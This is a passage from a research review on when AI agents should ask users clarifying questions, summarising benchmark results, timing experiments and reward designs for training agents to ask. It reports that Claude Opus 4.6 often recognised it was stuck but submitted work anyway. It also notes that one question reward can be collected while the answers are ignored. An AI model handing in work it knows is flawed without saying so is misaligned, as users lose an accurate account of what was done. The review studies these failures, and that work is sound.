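| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Database, GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
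| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

The fall in the pass rates overstates how rarely the agents asked, because one missed gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in 0.62⁴, or 15%, of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, the same as Opus 4.6's score on databases. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4-Pro, but it scored 17%. It probably asked about everything in a minority of tasks and little in the rest.

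On programming tasks, the two GPT models asked too little. Most of their questions concerned a real gap, but they resolved less than a third of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much the same on programming tasks, but on database tasks it found more of the gaps and asked more irrelevant questions. Opus 4.6 asked both too much and too little on programming tasks, since 72% of its questions were irrelevant and it left 64% of the gaps unresolved.

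Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without questioning it, so giving them a tool for asking questions hardly changed how they failed. In 45% of its failures to do what the user wanted, Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but handed in the work anyway, which suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

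All four models resolved fewer than 40% of the gaps in programming, although two resolved at least 60% in databases. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because programming has more established conventions. A model with a plausible default for handling an error does not detect a gap, but it is unlikely to have a default for how many seconds make a pit stop quick. Programming agents also have strong defaults for database hosts, so they would miss that gap in the coffee company's case.

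### Results for newer models

By 5 December 2026, Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard had scores for about 40 models, apparently also pass@3. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 38%, Claude Opus 5.5 59%, Gemini 4 Argon 62%, GPT-6 Astra 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 77%. Muse Wonder 1.0 had the highest score, 80%. Opus 4.6 averaged about 24% in the original experiments, so the leaderboard scores are comparable with each other but not with the earlier ones.

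Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.5 scored 40%, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored lower than Opus 4.7, although that difference is close to the margin of error.

Lack of skill explains few of the remaining failures. Scale Labs, which hosts the leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon at about 99% on a later version of SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are fully specified. On HiL-Bench they score 57% and 62%. The tasks differ, and half of HiL-Bench concerns databases, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

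There are two reasons to interpret the improvement cautiously. The prompt tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask about anything it can't resolve from the files. The scores therefore measure how well a model asks when told to, but many real prompts don't include that instruction. Also, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks.

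The best recent evidence on behaviour without that push comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026). It tested nine models on 74 web browser tasks, such as comparing products, hiring a freelancer or booking a stay. A simulated user with a detailed profile rewrote each complete instruction in her own words, often leaving things out or adding conditions. Four different users requested each task, and the agent could ask each of them up to five questions.

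The agents asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs. On tasks that only required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while none of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. About a quarter of the questions (24%) concerned a requirement the user had left out. The rest were of little use, with 53% about something the user had already said and 23% about neither.

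Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. This did not improve the share of requirements it met on the rewritten requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, the share fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated user answered the needless questions with new conditions that the checker didn't recognise. Some of that fall is due to the scoring, since an agent that respects a new condition is doing what its user wants.

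Asking more questions could have prevented only a small share of the failures. The agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. Of the runs that lost points, 17% lost them only because of requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent attempted a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong. In another 11%, the user had asked to see a draft or to take the last step herself, and the checker marked the agent down for stopping as she had asked.

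Users also differ in how much they leave out. Unmentioned requirements caused 23% of the losses with simulated older users and 6% with simulated experts. So an agent that asks everyone at the same rate will ask some people too much and others too little.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Companies can count how often their agents ask for clarification, but not how often they should have asked. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may influence the count.

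Interruptions give a rough sign of how often agents ask too little. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Multiplying these figures gives 2% to 3% of turns interrupted for that reason. Some of these didn't call for a question, because the agent could have found the answer in the files. But the figure omits wrong assumptions that users missed or noticed only after the agent had finished.

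Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. That is reassuring about deletions and sent emails, but it doesn't cover choices such as the database host, which can become hard to reverse even though each individual step is reversible.

Cursor, another maker of a programming agent, says its automatic review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The mode interrupts when a reviewing model objects to an action, so the 7% figure includes requests for approval but not clarifying questions.

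The number of questions an agent asks also shows little about what they were for. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines the records of one project in which a person and several agents sped up programs for graphics chips. Claude Code asked the person 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included the option of accepting the current state or stopping. Several turning points in the project came when the person answered with a question, which led the agent to take a measurement it could have taken at any time. By the look-or-ask standard, the agent should have taken the measurement instead of asking.

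Some users prefer to let the agent decide. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, distinguishes "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, from "expert nitpickers", who keep a stable goal and correct the agent's work closely. The nitpickers are the largest group. They will probably catch a wrong choice, though perhaps only after other work depends on it. A vague requester may be happy with any database host, but she is the least likely to notice if the agent's choice breaks a promise she made to her customers.

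### Which error dominates, and why one agent makes both

Models up to early 2026 more often ask too little than too much when missing information becomes apparent only during the work. This tendency is strongest in programming, where a familiar default hides the gap. The main exception is GPT-5.2, which asked in at least 81% of runs on every benchmark in LHAW. The newest models have largely stopped asking too little when a tool result signals that information is missing or the prompt tells them to ask. They still ask too little when nothing signals the gap, and most ask very little on browser tasks. Asking too much is harder to measure because few experiments include tasks where the agent shouldn't ask, but irrelevant questions are common even from agents that seldom ask.

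The same agent can ask both too much and too little, because it has to judge which gaps in its instructions matter as well as how readily to ask. An agent that judges this badly wastes questions on minor gaps and misses important ones. At the coffee company, it might ask the owner what colours she wants in the charts and never ask whether her customers' data may leave the country.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) measured how well agents identify the missing facts that would change a plan. In 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, a simulated operator knew facts that the request left out. A program that calculates the best plan determined which of these facts would change it. Zhou also included similarly worded facts that made no difference. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that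 didn't. The difference would be much larger for an agent that chose questions by their effect on the plan.

When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start.

Making an agent more willing to ask doesn't make it better at judging when or what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In programming, *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. Another method, which has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently, produces many unnecessary questions. Those differences can show that the request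 left a choice open, but the agent still has to judge whether the user would care.

Where information is missing matters too. LHAW and HiL-Bench both take programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, yet GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs in LHAW, while GPT-5.4-Pro resolved only 31% of the gaps in HiL-Bench. The models and measures differ, but so does the location of the gaps. LHAW removes information from the request, where a model can notice the omission on first reading. In HiL-Bench, the agent usually comes across the gap partway through its work, when it already has a plan and a plausible default.

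Most of these experiments probably overstate how much asking a question helps, because their simulated users answer too well. Zhou also recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. After an agent had proposed a faulty plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. An agent that works with real people may have to ask more precisely, or ask again, to get the same information.

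## When in a task the question should come

Even a well-chosen question can come too late. If the coffee company's agent asks about the spending limit at step 60, the owner gives the same answer she would have given at step 3, but changing the database host now takes 36 actions instead of one. The obvious remedy is front-loading, which means putting clarifying questions early in a task, before the choices they bear on. The argument for it has four premises:

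1. Early choices shape later steps.
2. Those steps are costly to redo.
3. The agent can tell at the start what it lacks.
4. The user can answer at the start.

If all four are true, an agent should ask everything it needs to know before it does anything else. The first two have fair evidence behind them, though only from small experiments. The other two are often false, so there is a case for asking early, but not for asking everything before starting work.

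### Early choices and later steps

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an irreversible early mistake limits which corrections are possible later. If the coffee company's agent deletes the old order records at step 5, it can't import them somewhere else at step 30, even if it asks a question then.

Mehta and Datta have some evidence on how soon an agent settles on a course. They found a link between similar internal states and similar behaviour, which appeared at about the third step and was strongest at the fourth, in runs that averaged about 12 steps. On a second set of questions, with runs of about five steps, the link was strongest at the third. An agent may therefore settle well before the middle of its run, though their measure can't show that any single run had become harder to change.

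A more direct test is to give agents the missing information at different moments and see how much it still helps.

### What a late answer is worth

Gulati and colleagues ran that test in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026. They start from a simple model. VOI(t) is the value of information when the answer arrives at step t. C(t) is the agent's commitment, meaning the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information. Then

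VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

An answer can help only with the work it can still change. If 60% of the work already rests on a guess, a correct answer can bring at most 40% of the benefit it would have had at the start, and perhaps less, because fitting it into half-finished work takes effort. One assumption of the model is that "committed actions cannot be undone".

The definition of C is flawed because C can fall as the agent becomes more committed. In the coffee company example, 12 of the agent's first 14 actions depend on the database host, so C is 86% at step 14. By step 60, 36 of its 60 actions do, so C has fallen to 60%, although the work it would have to redo has tripled. If the whole task takes 60 steps, dividing by 60 each time gives 20% and then 60%, which fits the idea of commitment better.

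The researchers used 84 task variants from LHAW, each made by deleting information from a complete request: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model first ran a task three times with complete instructions, and the researchers averaged the number of actions it took. They then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, as a message from the user such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so information supplied at 10% arrives at the first or second action.

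The agents also attempted each task with complete instructions and with no answer at all. With three attempts per setting, this came to 6,048 runs. These are the pass@3 results, with the number of pairings of a task with a model in brackets:

| Missing information | No answer | Answer at 90% | At 70% | At 50% | At 30% | At 10% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
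| MCP-Atlas: input (28) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint (23) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| MCP-Atlas: context (5) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany: input (50) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TheAgentCompany: constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
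| SWE-Bench Pro: goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input (24) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context (12) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

On MCP-Atlas, timing mattered most for questions about the goal. An answer 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as complete instructions, while one at 70% was no better than none. In one task, the user wanted data that would work in a spreadsheet, but the agents by default produced a format meant for programs. An answer at 10% let them use the right format from the start. When the answer came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

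Input information on the same benchmark lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find the right table or file by exploring. The researchers conclude that it stays useful until about the halfway point. But at 30% and 50% of the way through, its advantage over no answer is only 0.03, or about one pairing out of 28. The SWE-Bench Pro results support the conclusion better.

Several rows can't show an effect of timing. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better with complete instructions than with instructions that lacked constraints, so delaying the answer couldn't reduce any benefit. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so the timing of an answer could make little difference.

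### Does a late answer do harm?

Gulati and colleagues' table has 22 results for agents that received an answer 70% or 90% of the way through a task. Agents did better than with no answer in 12 of them, equally well in four and worse in six. These results contradict the abstract, which states that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer, whatever kind of information is missing. Three of the six negative differences are only 0.01, and the largest, for missing context on MCP-Atlas, comes from one pairing out of five. On SWE-Bench Pro, every late answer helped. With a missing goal, for example, agents scored 0.71 when the answer came at 90% and 0.46 when it never came.

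The abstract also states that the value of goal information falls to the baseline after 10%. But at 30% the result was still 0.50, compared with 0.40 without an answer. The researchers tested no point between 10% and 30%, so nobody knows how quickly the value falls.

These figures are rough. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means agents solved 9 of 18 pairings instead of 14, and since up to four models attempted each task, the 18 pairings may come from as few as five tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score for goals fell to 0.67 at 50% and rose again to 0.81 at 70%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Some tasks in that benchmark also needed only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five answers came at the first action. This probably makes late answers on SWE-Bench Pro look more useful than they were.

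In their own significance test, the researchers found a reliable benefit only for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and only up to the 30% mark. A cautious reading is that early answers help more than late ones, most clearly for goals in short tasks, and that a late answer is usually still worth having.

They also counted wasted work, meaning actions before the answer that did not occur in runs with complete instructions:

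| Answer arrives at | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 38% | 0.7 actions |
| 50% | 14% | 49% | 5.0 actions |
| 90% | 22% | 53% | 10.4 actions |

These figures are upper limits, because an action counts as waste if a fully informed agent would have skipped it, even if it helped the agent get oriented. In the office tasks, even when the answer came at the latest point, nearly four-fifths of the work already done would have been the same had the agent known the answer from the start. So early choices shape only some of the later steps.

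The waste figures also cast doubt on the assumption that agents can't undo committed actions. If commitment on MCP-Atlas was already 38% at the first answer, the bound would limit the gain from goal information to 62% of 40 points, or about 25, but the agents gained 38 points. They probably exceeded the bound because their first few actions were easy to repeat, though the comparison is loose, since the waste figure averages over all four kinds of information.

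For the coffee company, the study's larger limitation is that it measures lost effort rather than money or contracts. An agent 90% of the way through a task can switch to a different file format with a few more actions, but if it only then learns that customers' addresses had to stay in the country, it may already have sent them abroad. The scores can also understate the value of a late answer, for instance one that arrives the day before a free trial turns into a paid year.

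The right time to ask may also differ for newer models. Gulati and colleagues argue that it depends mostly on the task, because different models' results were similar across tasks and moments. But models that find the same tasks hard will produce similar results even if timing affects them differently. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared asking with proceeding from the same point in a run while they trained an agent. They argue that the value of the same question changes as the agent gets better at using answers and at managing without them. In all six of their comparisons, an agent did better when they kept updating their estimates of a question's value than when they froze them.

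### When agents ask of their own accord

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on seven office tasks with missing information:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average position of the first question | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 23 |
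| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions, even though its prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. Across the models, 72% of first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through the task.

Every task had a gap and GPT-5.2 asked in only about half of its sessions, so the rate alone doesn't show that it asked too much, although the researchers call its behaviour over-asking. Its questions may instead have been poor. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers treat the link between question quality and success only as a hypothesis.

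The paper also concludes that no model asked at the best time. This is less secure than it sounds, because the evidence for clarifying goals early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where goal information made no clear difference at any of the five moments. Timing is also measured as a share of each session's length, so a question at the third action comes 10% of the way through a 30-action session but 50% of the way through one in which the agent gave up after six. Still, very few first questions came in the opening actions, when agents that already knew what was missing had good reason to ask.

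### What the agent can know at the start

HiL-Bench tested how much an agent can know from the request alone. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks and let it ask questions, but removed its tools for inspecting the database, running queries and reading the business notes. It found 11% of the gaps in the tasks, compared with 63% when it had those tools.

The drop is partly due to the design of HiL-Bench, which aimed to stop agents from asking all their questions first. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the request often contained both conflicting statements. An ordinary request probably falls between HiL-Bench and LHAW, whose gaps are visible in the request itself. For example, the owner's request to "set up customer analytics" clearly lacks a goal, but the agent has to investigate to discover that the company has two web shops.

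An agent may also need several look-ups before it knows whether a task is possible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight before finding that there was no alternative. It would have helped to search for alternatives before cancelling. A question before that search would not have helped much, because neither the agent nor the user knew yet that there was a problem.

Models misjudge how much information they lack, even when everything relevant to that judgment is in view. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *CLEAT*, introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems with missing facts. In its logic puzzles, for example, the model sees rules and some known facts, and has to find out which further facts would settle whether a statement is true. The researchers can compute the smallest set of facts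 that suffices, and they call its size k.

Models almost never mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to name the missing facts, no model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. A model that asks all its questions at the start is therefore likely to leave some out without detecting the omission.

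### What the user can answer at the start

The user may not have the answers either. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Each person got one question on each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten straight away. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference on 85% of the questions, and when they asked for explanations, on 75%. The study is small and counts any written answer as a preference, however tentative, but the pattern is familiar. The coffee company's owner knows her budget, but she may not know whether she wants weekly or monthly figures until she has seen both, and she can't choose between two kinds of database until someone explains how they differ.

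Saracay and colleagues point out that if the simulated user in an experiment can answer everything, the agent's best strategy is to ask everything at the start, so such experiments favour early questions. The researchers built simulated shoppers whose preferences form only after a suitable question, example or explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when all preferences were stated in advance. After five turns of conversation with these shoppers, the agent and shopper together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time.

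Users form some preferences only after the agent mentions a detail they hadn't considered. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, a simulated user might learn from the agent that some running shoes contain carbon-fibre plates, and then want them. An opening question can't elicit that preference unless it mentions the plates. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30% of cases. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to respond to such vagueness by showing several options and narrowing them down as the user reacts. An agent can also do this at the start of a task, but it has to look up the options first.

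A simpler obstacle is that the user may be busy, which is a reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one fact and a user who is available only some of the time. In each period, the agent can search the records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can send the user a question at any point and withdraw it if it finds the fact first.

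Suppose a search adds 0.1 to a task's total burden, and a period of delay, sending a question and answering it add 1 each. The user is available half the time, and a search has a 50% chance of finding the fact. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one more piece of independent work should ask at once, because it can do that work while the user replies. If the user turns out to be away, it searches in the meantime. Asking at once means the user has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%, but the total burden is lower.

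With these costs, the extra work changes the best first move only if the chance that a search succeeds is between 42% and about 53%. But when the researchers allowed repeated searches, one more unit of independent work raised the expected number of answers from the user in at least 88% of the settings they tried. The coffee company's agent has plenty of work that doesn't depend on the database host, so this result favours asking about the host as soon as the agent knows it will need the answer. However, the model doesn't include the option to guess and carry on, and it assumes that the user knows the answer.

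### One batch of questions or several

An agent that asks early still has to decide whether to send its questions together. In MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues let models ask a fixed number of questions and varied how many they could ask at once. In logic and gene-regulation problems, models often gathered more of the facts they needed when they spread the questions over several turns.

An example from the paper, with arithmetic added, shows why. An agent has to identify an animal that can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it must ask everything at once, it needs three questions: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If it asks them one at a time in that order, it can stop after the first question for a shark and after the second for a dolphin. It then needs 2.25 questions on average if all four animals are equally likely.

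Asking questions over several turns also lets a model recover from a bad start. In logic puzzles with at least two missing facts, 12 of 14 models did almost as well (within five percentage points) when their first question failed to uncover a missing fact and their second succeeded as when their first succeeded. But in medical problems, where an early finding determines which test matters next, models that asked in the wrong order gave worse answers even when they got every fact they needed.

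There are exceptions. On some of the mathematics problems, models that could ask only one question per turn often stopped asking too soon and guessed. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that ten models also answered too early, and became more likely to do so as a conversation went on. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models that each held private information. With the total amount of text fixed, many pairs did no better over several turns than when one model summarised what it knew and the other acted immediately.

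MT-InfoSeek also treats every question as equally burdensome, but part of the burden on a person is the interruption. Suppose each interruption costs the owner $6 of her time and each answer another $4. Asking three questions in one message then costs $18, while asking an average of 2.25 questions in separate messages costs $22.50. So it makes sense to send questions together when their answers don't affect each other, such as what the spending limit is and whether data may leave the country. A question that depends on an earlier answer should wait. If the owner won't pay for any new service, the agent has no reason to ask which charting service she prefers.

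### How far to plan before looking again

An agent that doesn't ask can make a full plan from assumptions, or plan only as far as it can see. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on two tasks. In the first, an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect. A conservative agent moves to a room it can see, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent assumes a layout, plans the whole route and replans when it hits a wall. In the second task, the agent moves household objects between rooms and can use common sense to guess where things are.

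In general, both approaches reached similar accuracy but used different amounts of computation. In the coin task, the researchers gave the aggressive agents true statistics, such as that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. These agents then needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative ones, but more of their attempts failed. If a route relies on five such guesses and they are independent, it works only 0.86⁵, or 47%, of the time. Without the statistics, the aggressive agents saved few calls and failed far more often. In the household task, however, one version of the conservative agent failed more often than its aggressive counterpart.

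In the coin task, aggressive agents that wrote down their assumptions for a planning program treated the statistics almost as facts. A programming agent with a strong default for the database host behaves much the same way. But the task's statistics were always accurate, so it can't show what happens when the default is wrong for the user.

The researchers recommend long plans when the agent has good prior knowledge and failures do little harm, and short plans when failures do serious harm. They also tested a compromise in which the agent starts with long plans and switches to shorter ones after several failures. For agents that wrote their own plans, this reduced failures with almost no extra calls. The compromise suits a building where a wrong move produces only an error message, but not commitments, because the agent may not notice a failure until the harm is done. Neither task included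 a user who could have told the agent where the doors were.

### Looking first, then asking before other steps depend on the answer

Much of this evidence fits a simple policy: the agent first explores without changing anything, then asks before it takes the first step that others will depend on. At the coffee company, it would list the existing subscriptions, open the order tables of both web shops, read the notes in the shared files and compare prices at a few hosts. It would then send the owner one message, perhaps with two sample charts, asking what her spending limit is, where the data may go and whether the wholesale cafés count as customers. It would open an account with a host only after she replied.

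This policy keeps most of the benefit of front-loading, because reading takes little time and leaves nothing to reverse. In Gulati and colleagues' office tasks, none of the work before the 10% mark was wasted, since actions such as opening a browser and finding the right page are the same whatever the user wants. The policy also lets the agent look for gaps that aren't apparent from the request.

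When a step is final, checking in afterwards can't replace asking first. Zhao and colleagues report that in runs where Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a reservation even though its search had counted a second match, it mentioned the other match 63% of the time, but the cancellation had already gone through.

The policy needs some exceptions. If the goal is unclear, the agent may not know what to read. For example, it could spend an hour on the wrong records if it doesn't know whether the owner cares about customers who leave or about advertising. When the request clearly leaves out something the agent couldn't look up, the agent should ask immediately and explore while it waits, as Wang and colleagues' model suggests.

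Exploration can also mislead. Trinh and colleagues found that confusing database notes led agents to fix on the wrong table or definition, and that reading through a large program drew them towards plausible but incorrect solutions. Mehta and Datta's agents could only search and read, yet their behaviour settled within a few steps. Reading doesn't change the outside world, but it can give the agent a default assumption that keeps it from noticing missing information. As a precaution, the agent could write down the open questions before reading anything and cross one off only when it has found evidence that answers it.

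Recognising the right moment is harder still, because an agent can't tell from a single tool call how many later steps will depend on it. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) proposes a system that records each uncertain assumption in a graph, together with the later decisions that use it, and weighs a question by its effect on the whole task. In such a graph, the database host would be linked to the tables, the import, the queries and the charts, while the name of a report would have no links.

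One well-timed check-in won't catch everything. The owner may not know what she wants until she sees the first real chart, and the agent will discover some constraints only as it works. In those cases, the agent should first build something small that is easy to discard, such as charts from one week of orders, and ask again before it imports five years of them.

No experiment in this report directly compares this policy with asking everything first. Gulati and colleagues varied when the agent got answers, but not what it had read by then. The study by Trinh and colleagues varied what the agent could read, but not when it asked. A direct test would keep the agent, task and user the same and vary only whether the agent asked before reading, after reading, or after the first step that later steps depend on.

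## Whether agents can learn to ask before they commit

An agent has to recognise on its own when it has read enough and should ask, before other steps depend on the answer. Developers can train it to do so, place a separate rule between the agent and its tools, or write down how they want it to behave. Several experiments show that training improves how well agents ask. But none of the training methods described here bases the reward for a question on how hard a wrong choice would be to undo.

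### Why ordinary training can favour guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on whether the finished work passes a check. Trinh and colleagues point out that, in that case, an agent gets the same score for correctly guessing a missing requirement as for asking about it.

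Suppose a report could use calendar or fiscal quarters, and nothing in the files settles which. If a correct report scores 1, an agent that guesses is right half the time and averages 0.5, while an agent that asks scores 1 if someone answers. A score for finished work therefore favours asking. But if the training includes no user, asking scores nothing and guessing is always better. And if a default database host suits 95% of users, asking raises the average score by only 0.05, even if the wrong host costs each of the other users thousands of dollars.

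In one experiment, rewarding only the final answer taught a model little about asking, even though a simulated user was available. Li, Wu and Meng trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about company finances, and it asked for clarification on only 9% of the ambiguous questions. The model had never asked anything before this stage of training, so the reward had little asking to reinforce.

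### The HiL-Bench training run

Trinh and colleagues rewarded the questions themselves. They trained one version of Qwen3 32B, a model anyone can download, on database tasks and another on programming tasks. Each version had 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing.

The agent earns 0.3 for a question that hits one of the gaps planted in the task and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or concerns a gap it has already resolved. At the end, it also earns the share of gaps it has resolved:

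total reward = 0.3 × hits − 0.1 × misses + (gaps resolved / all gaps)

If a task has four gaps and an agent asks five questions that cover three of them, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. The reward doesn't depend on whether the finished work is correct, so an agent could earn all of it and ignore the answers.

*HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, gives the results. The Ask-F1 score falls when the agent misses gaps or asks irrelevant questions.

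| Trained on | Tested on | Ask-F1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | Database tasks | 18% → 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Programming tasks | Programming tasks | 4% → 21% | 1% → 7% |
| Programming tasks | Database tasks | 18% → about 30% | no figure |
| Database tasks | Programming tasks | 4% → about 12% | no figure |

The rise in pass@3 is the most encouraging result, because the reward did not include task success. With 30 test tasks, however, the rise amounts to solving about four more database tasks and two more programming tasks. The trained model still failed most tasks of both kinds.

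When the model was trained in one domain and tested in the other, its Ask-F1 gain was a little under half of what training in the tested domain produced. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve itself, not rules of thumb for one kind of work. That may be right, but both domains used the same question tool and the same kind of simulated user, so the model may partly have learned that using the tool helps. Every task had at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a request that called for no questions.

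The simulated user also matches each question to at most one gap. A message that asks about two gaps counts as one hit, so the agent learns to send its questions separately, even when a single message would interrupt a real user less.

### When a question pays under this reward

Let h be the chance that a question hits a gap. The average reward for asking it, leaving out the final reward, is

0.3h − 0.1(1 − h) = 0.4h − 0.1

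This is positive whenever h is above 25%. The final reward lowers the threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new hit adds another 0.25, so asking raises the expected reward whenever h is above about 15%.

The threshold is the same whatever is at stake. Suppose the coffee company's agent sees a 30% chance that the owner wants a different title on a report, and a 20% chance that she has promised customers that their data will stay in the country. The per-question reward averages 0.02 for asking about the title and −0.02 for asking about the data. But a wrong title costs perhaps a dollar to correct, so asking about it saves 30 cents on average and takes 10 dollars of her time. If moving the data later would cost 2,000 dollars, asking about the data saves 400 dollars on average. An agent trained on this reward alone would learn to ask about the title and not the data.

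The reward doesn't depend on timing either. A question about the database host earns 0.3 whether the agent asks it before opening an account or at step 60, when 36 actions depend on the answer. The value of an answer tends to fall as work proceeds, but an agent couldn't learn that from this reward.

### Rewarding what the answer adds

A question can hit the right topic and still bring back nothing useful. Li, Wu and Meng's method CIGAsk, published in September 2026, therefore rewards a question by how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct result with the reply and without it:

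gain = log P(correct result, given the reply) − log P(correct result, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. The agent earns 0.3 times the gain, or 0.42.

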